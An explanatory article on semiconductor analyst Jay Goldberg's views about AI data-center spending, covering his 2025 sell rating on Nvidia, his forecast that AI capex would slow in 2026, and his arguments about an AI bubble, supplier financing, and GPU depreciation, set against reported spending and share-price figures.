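# Jay Goldberg's views on AI data-center spending and the durability of AI compute demand

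## Who Jay Goldberg is and how AI data-center spending works

Jay Goldberg is an American semiconductor analyst at Seaport Research Partners, a firm that sells investment research. In April 2025 he advised investors to sell their shares in Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, partly because he expected spending on AI data centers to slow in 2026. For months he was the only Wall Street analyst to recommend selling. A handful of technology companies pay for most of the computing power that AI runs on, and much of Goldberg's work concerns how long they will keep paying and who loses if they slow down.

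Goldberg came to AI data-center spending from the wireless industry. According to the biography in The Wall Street Transcript's *Nvidia Capacity Limits Create Opening for AMD and Broadcom* (2026), he studied Chinese history at Berkeley, spent almost ten years in China and earned an MBA at the University of Chicago. After a period in investment banking, he became a senior analyst at Deutsche Bank, covering wireless and networking companies. In an interview for The Wall Street Transcript's *Wireless Semi Growth & Demand Drivers* (2010), under the name Jonathan Goldberg, he said he mainly followed Skyworks and Atheros and shared coverage of Qualcomm. He then ran investor relations and corporate development at Peregrine Semiconductor and worked on strategy in Qualcomm's data-center group.

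Goldberg later founded D2D Advisory, a consultancy for the electronics industry. He writes a blog, Digits to Dollars, and hosts The Circuit, a podcast on the chip business, with the technology analyst Ben Bajarin. The podcast had reached episode 170 by June 2026. In May 2024 the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference, still listed him as D2D's analyst, so he was working as a consultant and had no stock rating to defend when he wrote and spoke in 2023 and early 2024.

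### Ratings, share prices and forecasts

Seaport is a sell-side firm, meaning it sells research and trading services to fund managers. A sell-side analyst rates each share and usually sets a price target, the price the analyst expects the share to reach, most often within a year. A sell rating is advice to sell the share. It reflects the analyst's view of the share's price, and only indirectly of the company.

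An analyst who says "sell" can be right even if the company goes on to have an excellent year. Suppose a company earns $4 a share and its shares trade at 40 times that, or $160. Over the next year profit grows by a quarter, to $5 a share, but investors become less enthusiastic and will pay only 25 times profit. The share price falls to $125. If investors had kept paying 40 times profit, the price would have risen to $200 and the analyst would have been wrong, even though the business performed the same.

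A company's share price can barely move even when its revenue grows quickly. In February 2026 Nvidia announced that its quarterly revenue had risen 73% to $68.1 billion, but Fortune (2026) reported that the shares had gained less than 1%.

A forecast that customers will order fewer chips can support a sell rating, since fewer orders mean less profit. But even if the forecast is correct, the rating can still be wrong if investors had expected something worse.

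Goldberg was already distinguishing between Nvidia's business and its share price when he was still a consultant. In February 2024, when he and Bajarin discussed Nvidia's latest results on The Circuit, Goldberg said that the company "is doing great" but that the stock "scares me a lot". He worried about who held the shares and how much they had paid. Many private investors had bought in, and they were trading against hedge funds that spent heavily to track Nvidia's supply chain. The price left so little room for disappointment that he thought a misstep on an earnings call could cut it by 10%. He was fairly relaxed about demand for the chips, which he called "pretty solid".

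### How the money reaches the chipmakers

Some people pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, and some companies pay each time their software sends a request to an AI model. That money goes to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend much of it, along with money from investors, on computing for training and inference. Training produces a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting it. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A developer pays for training before the model has earned anything, whereas the cost of inference rises and falls with use. Developers keep buying more capacity partly because of AI scaling, the practice of improving models by using more computing power and data.

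Most developers rent their computing. The biggest providers are the hyperscalers, the companies that run computing at the largest scale, chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta. They also use a great deal of computing themselves, and Google and Meta build their own AI models. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

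These companies' spending on data centers and their chips is capital expenditure (capex), or money spent on long-lived assets. Most of it pays for equipment. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*, which draws on a Brookings Institution analysis, puts the cost of a representative 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion. Computing and networking hardware accounts for $5.6 billion, the building for $2.2 billion and power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. The same article puts the five largest hyperscalers' projected 2026 capex at about $800 billion. That is more than the cash their operations generate, so some of the money has to come from savings, borrowing or new investors.

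Companies deduct capex from profit gradually, through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years they expect to use it. If a company expects $5.6 billion of equipment to last five years, it charges $1.12 billion a year against profit. If it expects the equipment to last seven years, it charges $0.8 billion a year, though the equipment costs the same. A cloud company that stops buying chips still has years of charges ahead for the chips it already owns, and it needs paying customers to cover them.

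The next link is the chip designer. Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and most of those are Nvidia's, with AMD a distant second. More than half of Nvidia's revenue comes from five hyperscalers, according to Fortune. Those customers also design custom chips, called ASICs, for their own workloads, usually with outside help. Google has the TPU and Amazon has Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group, describes Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on the TPU and names Marvell and Alchip among the firms that support Amazon's design team. Nearly all these designers have their chips made by Taiwan's TSMC, so TSMC still gets the manufacturing work when Nvidia loses a sale to a hyperscaler's custom chip.

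Chipmakers also sometimes help customers pay for their chips through investments, guarantees or purchases. This is called supplier financing, and critics call such arrangements circular deals. The best-known example is Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, which Goldberg and other guests discussed on The Information's program *OpenAI's & Nvidia Close Ties, Distyl AI's $1.8B Valuation* (September 2025). A capacity backstop is a narrower arrangement in which the supplier promises to buy any computing capacity its customer cannot sell. Both make it harder to tell how much of the demand would exist without the supplier's help.

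Chipmakers are paid when they deliver, while everyone further up the chain has to earn the money back over several years. So far the chip companies have done best. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), analyst Jim Covello argued that business users, model developers and hyperscalers had all yet to show a return on their spending, and that chip companies could not remain the only beneficiaries. His reading is skeptical, but it identifies the weak point of the chain, because a chipmaker's future orders depend on customers further up deciding that their last round of spending was worth it.

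### Goldberg's views in 2023 and 2024

Goldberg set out his early position on July 21, 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared, in an episode he and Bajarin devoted to AI chips. He wanted to know whether AI would expand the semiconductor market or AI chips would only take sales from other chips, how the inference market would develop, and whether anyone could displace Nvidia.

After some back and forth, Goldberg came to expect the market to grow. TSMC had just reported that AI servers were cutting into sales of ordinary ones. Goldberg put this down to timing. The hyperscalers had set their capex budgets before the rush began, so at first any extra dollar for AI had to come from something else. He expected the next budgets to be bigger. His evidence was partly anecdotal. He had spoken to the owner of a second- or third-rate data-center site that had electricity, in a region where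 the prime location had run out of capacity, and all the hyperscalers were suddenly calling. He predicted that building would spike over the following year. The prediction was a good one, and by the next spring he and Bajarin were recording an episode about how fast capex was climbing.

Goldberg's predictions about inference have held up less consistently. He expected it to take the vast majority of spending eventually, with training falling to perhaps 10% in five years. He thought GPUs were too expensive to handle all of it and expected hyperscalers to turn to custom chips. He also argued that the economics worked only if a good part of inference moved onto phones and laptops, where the customer pays for the hardware. Yet in the same conversation he wondered how much anyone would pay to have a chatbot work in airplane mode. He had grown more doubtful by early 2024, when he asked in *Wrestling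 with AI and the AIpocalypse we should be worried about* whether people would pay even one more dollar to run AI on the device when the cloud did the job. Meanwhile, data-center spending rose even though phones had not taken over the load.

Goldberg said he was not bearish on Nvidia "by any means". The company had close to 100% of the training market. He expected its advantage from CUDA, the software layer programmers use to get the most out of its chips, to fade from a peak. But Nvidia also sold networking, complete systems and ready-made models, and most businesses would find it easiest to buy the whole package. He thought the hyperscalers, by contrast, would never accept complete dependence on one supplier, so Nvidia could not extend its near-monopoly to inference.

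But Goldberg said all this did not make Nvidia a stock to bet against, "setting aside cyclical factors", which he expected to blow up "in a few quarters because they always do".

The chip industry has long distinguished between cycles and long-term trends. When chips are scarce, customers order early and order extra. Once supply catches up, they draw down their stock, and new orders fall much more than actual use does. Even without stockpiling, a chipmaker's sales depend on how much capacity its customers add, not on how much they already own. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips and adds 50,000 one year and 40,000 the next. Its fleet has nearly doubled in two years, but its supplier's sales fell by a fifth in the second year. Sales can fall this way even if AI use never stops growing. A break in the trend would mean that users wanted less AI computing than the industry had built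 for, and clearing excess stock would not fix that.

Goldberg applied the distinction later in 2023 in a TechSpot essay, *A look at Nvidia's skyrocketing stock and what's next*. Rumors had spread online that Nvidia's results were not genuine, but he rejected them and said real demand was behind the results. He thought supply would probably catch up at some point in 2024 and earnings would pause, which would hurt the shares because they traded at such a high multiple of profit. He still saw no foreseeable threat to the company's long-term position.

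By the spring of 2024, Goldberg had stopped saying when he expected a downturn. In *10 Things We Hate About Nvidia*, he wrote that the risk of a "major reset" had grown along with Nvidia's sales and the size of its systems, because the company sits at the end of the supply chain where orders swing most in a downturn. But he did not forecast a reset soon. The mechanism he described is real, and Nvidia had been through such downturns before. However, his earlier prediction of trouble within a few quarters was wrong. Two and a half years after he made it, Nvidia's February 2026 results showed revenue still growing by 73% a year.

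He also underestimated how quickly the market would grow. On the February 2024 episode, he and Bajarin discussed Nvidia's suggestion that the market for data-center chips would double in five years, from $250 billion to $500 billion. Goldberg thought such talk raised expectations that would later hurt the company. Two years later, Nvidia's sales alone were running at about $270 billion a year, based on its latest quarter.

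That spring's essay already discussed two of his later themes, custom chips and neoclouds. He ranked custom chips as the most serious competition Nvidia faced, with Google well ahead of the other hyperscalers. There were roughly a dozen neoclouds, which he called "AI factories", and Nvidia had invested in many of them. He thought they were likely to cause problems "somewhere down the road".

He had not yet called the spending a bubble. In the essay from early 2024, he took a position between the enthusiasts and those who thought AI was a fad, and expected demand to grow with "ups and downs". He saw mundane gains of 10% or 20% in software that people already used, which he thought were valuable when added up across the industry. He thought the worst case for Nvidia was that generative AI would fade as a consumer product and leave too few uses that people cared about. Losing market share to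 AMD mattered far less.

The podcast regularly discussed whether those uses would pay for the data centers. *Capex to the Moon!* (Bajarin and Goldberg, 2024), released on April 29, covered the rapid growth in capex at Google, Microsoft and Amazon and its connection to revenue growth. According to the episode summary, the hosts also discussed how hard it was to earn money from AI investments without clear consumer uses, and considered candidates such as smart glasses, self-driving cars and robots. They returned to the problem in July in *The AI Big $$$ Question* (The Circuit, 2024), which mixed optimism and pessimism. Its thesis was that companies were using AI mainly as a feature to improve what they already did, and that no consumer use yet justified the investment. The summaries do not separate the two hosts' opinions, but the concern about consumer uses matches what Goldberg had written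 under his own name a few months earlier.

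## The 2025 forecast that AI spending would slow in 2026

On April 30, 2025, Goldberg began covering Nvidia for Seaport with a sell rating and a price target of $100, 8% below the previous day's close of about $109. Even this small predicted fall put him at odds with the rest of Wall Street. In *Nvidia Gets A Rare 'Sell' Rating On Wall Street*, Ashraf counted 55 analysts who recommended buying the stock and seven who recommended holding it. Their average target was $164.29, about 50% above the price.

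### The argument behind the sell rating

Goldberg wrote that Nvidia was one of the main beneficiaries of the AI boom, but that its prospects were "well understood and largely priced into the stock". He had voiced the same worry in February 2024, when he thought the share price left little room for disappointment.

He also thought results could hardly beat expectations, because Nvidia had already sold everything it could make. A month later he told Sternlicht (2025), in *The only analyst on Wall Street who has a 'sell' on Nvidia*, that TSMC had reached the limit of what it could produce for Nvidia and that investors knew it. "We know what the upside is; there's not much of it left," he said. When a factory is full, extra demand lengthens the queue and adds little to the current quarter's sales. This reasoning is sound in the short run, but it no longer holds once TSMC and its suppliers add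 capacity.

In a document he shared for Sherwood News' *There's only one Wall Street analyst with a sell rating on Nvidia*, Goldberg predicted that many of Nvidia's customers would probably slow their AI budgets in 2026 because they were still looking for returns on their "significant investments" in AI. This assumes that managers will stop raising a budget that has not paid off within a year or two.

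Goldberg also thought Nvidia's systems were hard to install because they needed more elaborate cooling and configuration than ordinary data centers, and more work to coordinate the machines. A customer still struggling to switch on its last delivery may well put off the next one. And Nvidia's largest customers were "all looking to design their own chips", which could reduce its sales even if total spending held up.

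Goldberg had reasons for his sell rating on Nvidia besides the slowdown he expected in AI spending. He acknowledged that AI might do well in 2025 but said Nvidia was "likely to underperform relative to peers". He also worried about trade policy. Nvidia had just warned of a $5.5 billion writedown after the US government required a license to export its H20 chip to China.

He also named a risk to his own case: "unforeseen advances" in AI could set off another surge in demand.

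### What the bulls expected

Most bullish analysts' case for Nvidia did not depend on such a surprise. In May 2025, according to Sternlicht, analysts expected Nvidia's quarterly revenue to rise 66% from a year earlier, to $43 billion, and its profit to rise 31%, to $19 billion. If growth continued at close to that pace, Nvidia's earnings would soon make its shares look cheap. Loop Capital had the highest price target, $250, and Sherwood News took this to mean that Loop thought a fresh surge in demand was more likely than not.

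Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the broadest version of the case on a February 2026 earnings call, which *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year* (Oreskovic, 2026) covered. He said the world had been investing $300 billion to $400 billion a year in conventional computing, and that AI needed 1,000 times as much computation. He concluded that the world needed far more than $700 billion worth of capacity for producing tokens, the small units of data that AI models process.

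Huang sells the chips, and his argument leaves out the falling price of each computation, which means that a thousand times more computation does not cost a thousand times more money. He also attached a condition: "If we continue to believe there's value in it". Goldberg's forecast depended on customers beginning to doubt that value.

### Spending in 2026

The slowdown that Goldberg predicted did not come in 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capex in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked what the same four companies planned for 2026 and found that their combined plans grew during the year:

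| Company | 2026 capex planned in January | 2026 capex planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The nearly $700 billion that Oreskovic reported in February covers five hyperscalers, so comparing it with the four companies' total for 2025 somewhat overstates the increase. But a like-for-like comparison leads to the same conclusion, since the January plans already implied growth of about 60% and the October plans imply about 80%. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and Google $91 billion, so both are on course to roughly double their capex in a year.

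Actual spending has followed the plans. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In the first nine months they spent over $515 billion, already well above their total for all of 2025.

Spending did not slow in 2026, either by shrinking or by growing less quickly than before. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their capex grew by around 60% in 2025 and even faster in 2026.

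AI spending does not seem to have slowed, though total capex could in principle hide a slowdown because it also covers things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Capex at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, doubled over the year to the third quarter. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up 110%. Its total revenue rose 103% to $115.8 billion, compared with the 73% growth it had announced in February.

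Between July and October, Microsoft did cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion. But it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late, which suggests a shortage of supply.

The companies don't expect a slowdown in 2027 either. They have told investors that capex will "accelerate", "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more" that year, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. They could still cut these plans, and the three that reported negative free cash flow in the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta, may come under pressure to do so.

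### Where the forecast went wrong

Goldberg's doubts about returns were reasonable in April 2025, but he was wrong to expect that they would lead customers to slow their spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that AWS could grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. A manager who believes that will keep building even if the last round of spending hasn't paid for itself yet.

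Some customers may also be earning more than Goldberg expected. Goldman Sachs' Nvidia analysts thought hyperscalers and neoclouds were making good money on the data centers they already ran, according to *英伟达柏林GTC说了什么*, a Chinese summary by 龙 of their October 2026 research. Their colleague Jim Covello had argued the same year that hyperscalers had yet to show a return. Both views could be true, since a data center can comfortably cover its running costs long before it has repaid its construction cost.

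The belief that Nvidia had little room to beat expectations also proved wrong. In the quarter before its latest one, Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion, compared with the $92.1 billion analysts expected, and it beat their earnings estimates for the fifth time in a row (Thoelcke, *Only One Analyst Rates Nvidia a Sell*, 2026). The supply chain produced far more than it could in 2025. Nvidia then forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter after its latest results (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

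Goldberg's claim about installation was better supported. In October 2026 Nvidia introduced a containerized data-center module, due in early 2027, that is meant to cut deployment from months to two weeks. Nvidia would have had little reason to develop it unless installation was a real problem for its customers, though that problem did not stop them from buying.

The "unforeseen advances" he had listed as a risk explain part of the miss. On the February 2026 call, Huang said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had reached an inflection point within "the last two or three months" and were creating a new wave of demand. That timing fits the increases in capex plans between January and July better than it fits the January plans themselves. The four companies had already committed to $640 billion or more by January, and they probably did not set budgets that large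 because of a few weeks of enthusiasm for agents. Spending would probably have grown strongly even without the surprise.

By August 2025 Nvidia's share price had climbed far above Goldberg's $100 target, but he kept the target and his sell rating. Invezz's *Nvidia stock* quoted the note he sent clients after Nvidia's results that month. Although he had worried about supply problems in the spring, he conceded that the rollout of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, was "progressing in line with expectations". But he was "increasingly concerned about near-term demand", because "few companies have found ways to drive revenue from AI beyond coding tools". He wrote that the industry was spending so much that it needed uses with larger audiences.

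This was a coherent reason to stay bearish, but it didn't indicate when customers would run out of patience. It also barely addressed coding tools, which turned out to be an early form of the agents Huang praised six months later.

### The share price

Judged by Nvidia's share price, Goldberg's call did badly for a long time and then abruptly improved. By December 16, 2025, the stock had risen 62% since his April note, to about $177. He kept his price target at $100 for months as the stock climbed, so the fall it implied grew from 8% in April to 37% by the time of the Sherwood News article and as much as 45% in August. By November 2025 he had raised the target to $140.

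Goldberg kept this view and chose shorting Nvidia as his top idea for 2026. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. They lose money if the price rises, so shorting is a stronger commitment than advising clients to sell.

The short position lost money for most of 2026. Thoelcke put the stock's average price over the 200 trading days to early November at about $205, and it stood at $216 when Goldman Sachs published its research in late October. The stock then fell steeply. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin, reported a price of $136.81 during trading on December 4, 2026, down 9.14% on the day. The stock closed down 7.81%, according to 东方财富网's *周五热门美股、中概股收盘一览* (2026). Together, these figures imply a closing price of about $139, just below Goldberg's $140 target.

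An investor who shorted the share in mid-December 2025 was therefore ahead by about a fifth, before costs. Four weeks earlier, with the share at $187, the same investor would have been losing about 5%, so any judgment of his top idea for 2026 depends heavily on the date. The original rating is easier to judge. The $100 target was a miss, and anyone who sold at $109 in April 2025 gave up a gain of 27%, even after the recent fall.

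The decline came from investors paying less for each dollar of Nvidia's earnings. Earnings rose from $1.30 a share in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 to $2.70 in the same quarter of fiscal 2027. But the share price fell from about 34 times annualized earnings (the latest quarter's multiplied by four) in mid-December 2025 to about 13 times on December 4, 2026. Goldberg had warned of that kind of fall since he was a consultant.

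He deserves less credit for predicting why the stock fell. It fell while Nvidia's board was investigating Huang over his relationship with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of working for China. Aletheia Capital withdrew its buy rating in November, partly because of "potential turmoil at the company". But investors had also begun to share the worry at the center of Goldberg's forecast, and they acted on it before the hyperscalers did. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) linked the December 4 losses to doubts about whether AI could earn enough to justify the investment, made worse by a report that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets.

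Goldberg still rated Nvidia a sell on November 10, 2026, the latest date for which his rating is documented. He was the only one of 73 analysts to do so, according to MarketWatch's *Even Wall Street's lone Nvidia bear says forcing out CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). But he told clients that forcing Huang out "would be a mistake for everyone involved", because he saw nobody ready to take over. Huang stepped down days later, and Nvidia reinstated him before the end of the month.

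The bulls' average target of $164 in April 2025 proved far better than Goldberg's $100, since the share price passed it within eight months. By early November 2026 their average had risen to $327, and 59 of the 62 analysts in Thoelcke's count recommended buying. The share price would have to more than double from $139 to reach that target.

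## Why Goldberg sees a bubble in AI spending

Goldberg uses the term "AI bubble" mostly for spending on data centers, and only partly for the price of AI shares. In October 2025 he told Bloomberg that companies were building data centers "for what are largely psychological reasons". He predicted that the spending would stop at some point, "and the whole thing will tumble down, and we'll reset", according to Hamid's *Jay Goldberg stands alone with the only Nvidia sell rating*.

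A month earlier, in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$100-billion OpenAI deal raises concerns over sustainability* (2025), he had pointed out that Nvidia's shares were not that expensive relative to its profits, compared with technology shares in the 1990s. So the fall in AI shares in late 2026 doesn't settle whether he was right. Goldberg's prediction requires customers to stop buying, and in late 2026 their capital spending was still growing quickly. In *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*, Thompson (2026) noted that Nvidia had lost nearly 40% of its market value since October but still answered the title's question with a firm no.

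Goldberg was the only analyst with a sell rating, but many people shared his view of the boom. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered "Yes" when asked whether there was an AI bubble. Goldberg had expected to fight his big clients over the rating, but "most of them quietly agree with me", he said in an interview quoted in Wilkins's *Wall Street Analyst Warns That Nvidia Is Facing Serious Trouble*.

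### The telecom comparison

Goldberg compares AI spending to the telecom buildout of the late 1990s. Phone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to fill it, and some equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products. Traffic grew, but not fast enough to pay for all the cable. Orders collapsed and many of the borrowers went bankrupt. Cisco, which sold them network equipment, had been one of the most successful companies of the boom, and in October 2025 its shares still hadn't regained their 2000 peak.

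The people who built those networks were right that the internet would matter. Goldberg thinks the same could happen with AI, which he expects to be "fundamental to our lives". He told Bloomberg Television that no technology this big had ever been adopted "in a straight line", and a company that builds for steady growth in adoption can run out of money during a pause.

AI construction has grown fast enough to invite comparison with the telecom boom. In the US GDP figures, spending on data-center infrastructure more than quadrupled from $9.5 billion in early 2020 to $40.4 billion in mid-2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). But much of the fiber lay unused after the telecom boom, whereas AI chips have been in short supply. Moon Surana, a portfolio manager at Harding Loevner, saw no idle GPUs or overcapacity, according to Wallstreetcn's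 *Set a target price of $100!* (2025). Morgan Stanley's Joseph Moore wrote a few weeks later that customers' "biggest anxiety" was getting enough Nvidia products. A year after that, Microsoft still attributed its lower spending to late deliveries of capacity.

The shortage is good evidence against the idea that companies are building mostly for psychological reasons, since somebody is using the chips. But it doesn't prove the use is profitable, because AI developers can pay for computing with investors' money. Moore's remark supports Goldberg a little, since anxious customers may be ordering more than they need.

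The two booms would also leave different things behind. A host of The Circuit, who isn't identified in the episode summary, argued that bubbles waste capital as they grow but leave behind infrastructure that later businesses use. This argument applies better to fiber than to AI. Fiber cables can carry traffic for decades, while about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus goes on computing and networking hardware that ages within years. The buildings and power connections would last much longer.

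### A few large buyers

Goldberg thinks AI spending depends on six companies: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI. "It's like four or five companies are holding the whole thing up," he said in a November 2025 debate with Bajarin on The Information's *Nvidia Bull vs. Bear, White House AI Executive Order* (2025). Shanthi M reported the remark in *Is Nvidia's Lone Bear Vindicated?* (2025).

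A supplier with five equal customers loses a tenth of its sales when one of them halves its orders, compared with 0.5% for a supplier with a hundred equal customers. The big AI buyers also compete with one another, so each has a reason to keep spending while its rivals do. If one decided that competing was no longer worthwhile, the others would find it easier to slow their spending too.

Nvidia's customer base appears to have broadened since Goldberg made the remark. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products and all other customers bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the other customers, who include neoclouds, industrial companies, and governments and businesses with their own data centers, had nearly tripled in a year. The two groups' growth rates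 imply that the hyperscalers' share of data-center sales fell from about 69% to 56% over that year.

This change is real, but there are fewer independent buyers than it suggests. Neoclouds rent much of their capacity to the same few companies. CoreWeave, for example, has relied heavily on Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia also supports some of the new demand. Thoelcke reported that Nvidia's management expects AI developers' purchases backed by the company's balance sheet to make up "roughly a quarter of our business next year". At the latest quarter's level of sales, that would be about $29 billion per quarter.

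### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI worried Goldberg more than any other buyer because it had no profitable older business to pay for its plans. In September 2025, it signed a $300 billion deal with Oracle, and Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. "Where's the rest going to come from?" Goldberg asked on BNN Bloomberg. He thought OpenAI could probably raise the money but wondered what it would have to concede to investors.

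By November Goldberg was asking how much of Nvidia's long-term outlook depended on OpenAI. He described OpenAI as "essentially a startup" that was burning cash while planning to spend a trillion dollars in five years.

OpenAI's results since then give his view some support. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. According to The Wall Street Journal, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A trillion dollars over five years is $200 billion a year, about four times that revenue.

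These numbers show that OpenAI still needs outside money to keep its promises to suppliers, which was Goldberg's point. Demand for AI is real, though, since a company whose sales triple in a year is clearly selling something people want.

He also worried that businesses were getting little from AI. In late 2025 he told MarketWatch that business adoption was "tepid", according to AllMind AI's *Only one analyst has a sell rating on Nvidia*, which also cites an MIT study that found "zero return" on 95% of AI investments. That finding is now weak evidence about whether AI investments can be profitable, because it predates the spread of AI agents in 2026.

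Anthropic's growth is a better test of whether the industry depends on OpenAI. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Jensen Huang's Resignation Ends the AI Trade as One Block* (2026), which summarizes a podcast by the investor Steve Eisman. Eisman found this uncompelling beside Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments, but revenue that grows 45% a quarter more than quadruples in a year. If OpenAI got into trouble, at least some of its customers could switch to another provider, and their computing would still need chips.

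Eisman also objected to Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which he called a "virtual holding company". This objection is harder to answer because Anthropic reduces the industry's dependence on OpenAI, but not on Nvidia's willingness to finance its own customers.

### How a supplier can pay for its own sales

Goldberg called Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI "somewhat circular", summing it up as "Here's US$100 billion, OpenAI, now you can use it to buy our product." He thought Nvidia wanted a large customer that would stay loyal, because the hyperscalers, which had dominated the market for data-center chips for a decade, were now designing their own. But he thought the arrangement made it hard to tell how much demand was real, and how highly investors should value sales that Nvidia was "effectively paying for".

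A capacity backstop is harder to spot than an investment, because the supplier may pay nothing for years. Suppose a chipmaker sells a cloud company $1 billion of chips and promises to buy any computing capacity that the cloud company can't rent out. If the cloud company finds enough customers, the promise costs the chipmaker nothing. If it finds too few, the chipmaker might pay $150 million for capacity it doesn't need. The cloud company has then paid a net $850 million for its chips, a discount of 15%. The chipmaker still recorded $1 billion of revenue when it delivered them, and the $150 million shows up later as an expense.

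The promise helps the cloud company even if the chipmaker never pays, because lenders charge less when they know a rich company will rent any unused machines.

CoreWeave disclosed an arrangement of this kind in September 2025. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The backstop lasts more than six years, so it covers most or all of the period over which a cloud company would normally depreciate chips installed in 2025. It protects CoreWeave from a shortage of customers and from the risk that its chips go out of date.

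At the end of November 2025, Goldberg pointed to a larger item, the $26 billion that Nvidia had committed to spend on cloud computing. Nvidia said the money was for research and development and for DGX Cloud, a service that runs on other companies' data centers. According to Asianet Newsable, Goldberg thought the commitment worked more like a rebate, with Nvidia agreeing to take its customers' excess capacity.

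Both descriptions could be partly true. Nvidia needs a lot of computing to design chips and train models. To the extent that it would have rented the capacity anyway, it is paying for something it needs rather than giving a discount. Accounting rules similarly treat a payment to a customer as a reduction in the seller's revenue, normally, unless the seller receives a separate service that is worth the price. The $26 billion figure alone can't show how much of the capacity Nvidia needed, so Goldberg's reading is plausible but unproven.

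Goldberg complained that Nvidia's accounts were opaque, but he did not accuse the company of fraud, and he said that online speculation about its accounts was not evidence of wrongdoing. One widely shared essay alleging a $610 billion fraud attributed statements about Nvidia to a distributor that never made them, according to Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, which is itself critical of the company.

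Nvidia answered the fraud claims in a November 2025 note to analysts, saying that its investments in other companies were small compared with its revenue and that those companies earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia. This was a good answer at the time, but the sums have since grown. By the summer of 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed $108.5 billion of other companies' obligations. By November, its commitments to suppliers and customers came to $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Suppliers account for $390 billion of that, which leaves about $150 billion for customers.

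Nvidia's customers were also taking longer to pay, an average of 60 days, up from 45. At that summer's rate of sales, the extra 15 days meant they owed Nvidia about $16 billion more at any one time. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, acknowledged the criticism, saying, "We know some will call this circular financing."

Later events have supported this argument more than Goldberg's other arguments for a bubble. In 2025 he was worried about an unsigned deal and a few unusual commitments. A year later Nvidia expected to support a large part of its own sales. The sales are real, since OpenAI and Anthropic use the computing to serve paying customers, but Nvidia now bears much more of the loss if those customers can't pay. Goldberg had warned that supplier financing helps while sales are rising, but in a downturn "it amplifies the decline".

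### How long the chips last

A chip buyer's annual profit depends on how quickly it depreciates the chips. A company that buys $30 billion of GPUs and expects them to last six years deducts $5 billion a year from its profit. If it expects them to last three years, it deducts $10 billion a year. Its annual profit is then $5 billion lower for the first three years and $5 billion higher for the next three. The total deduction is the same either way, so the company's total profit over the six years depends on whether the chips can still earn money in years four to six.

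Cloud companies have gradually lengthened the period over which they depreciate servers. Amazon extended the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, and the industry later moved to about six. In 2025 Amazon returned to five years for some servers. Later that year Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, helped make depreciation a popular argument against AI shares (Fortune, 2025).

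Goldberg and Bajarin spent much of an episode of The Circuit, *Talking GPU Depreciation, OCP Takeaways* (2025), on the dispute, but the episode's summary gives neither host's opinion. The clearest record of Goldberg's view is AllMind AI's summary of his MarketWatch interview. He said that AI chips were going out of date faster, while the time they took to pay for themselves had grown from six months in 2022 to between 18 months and two years.

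If Goldberg is right, buyers have less room for error than they used to. A chip that pays for itself in two years earns a profit for four more if it lasts six years, but for only one more if it lasts three. His figures imply that the business is becoming less profitable, but that buyers still get their money back within the shorter lifespan. Rental prices would have to fall further for them to lose money.

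DSHR's Blog (2025) quoted a calculation that shortening the depreciation period for servers to three years would cut the combined value of five big technology companies by $780 billion, and that shortening it to two years would cut their value by $1.6 trillion. The calculation assumes that investors would value the companies at the same multiple of profits even after profits fell. They might react less strongly to an accounting change that doesn't affect the companies' cash.

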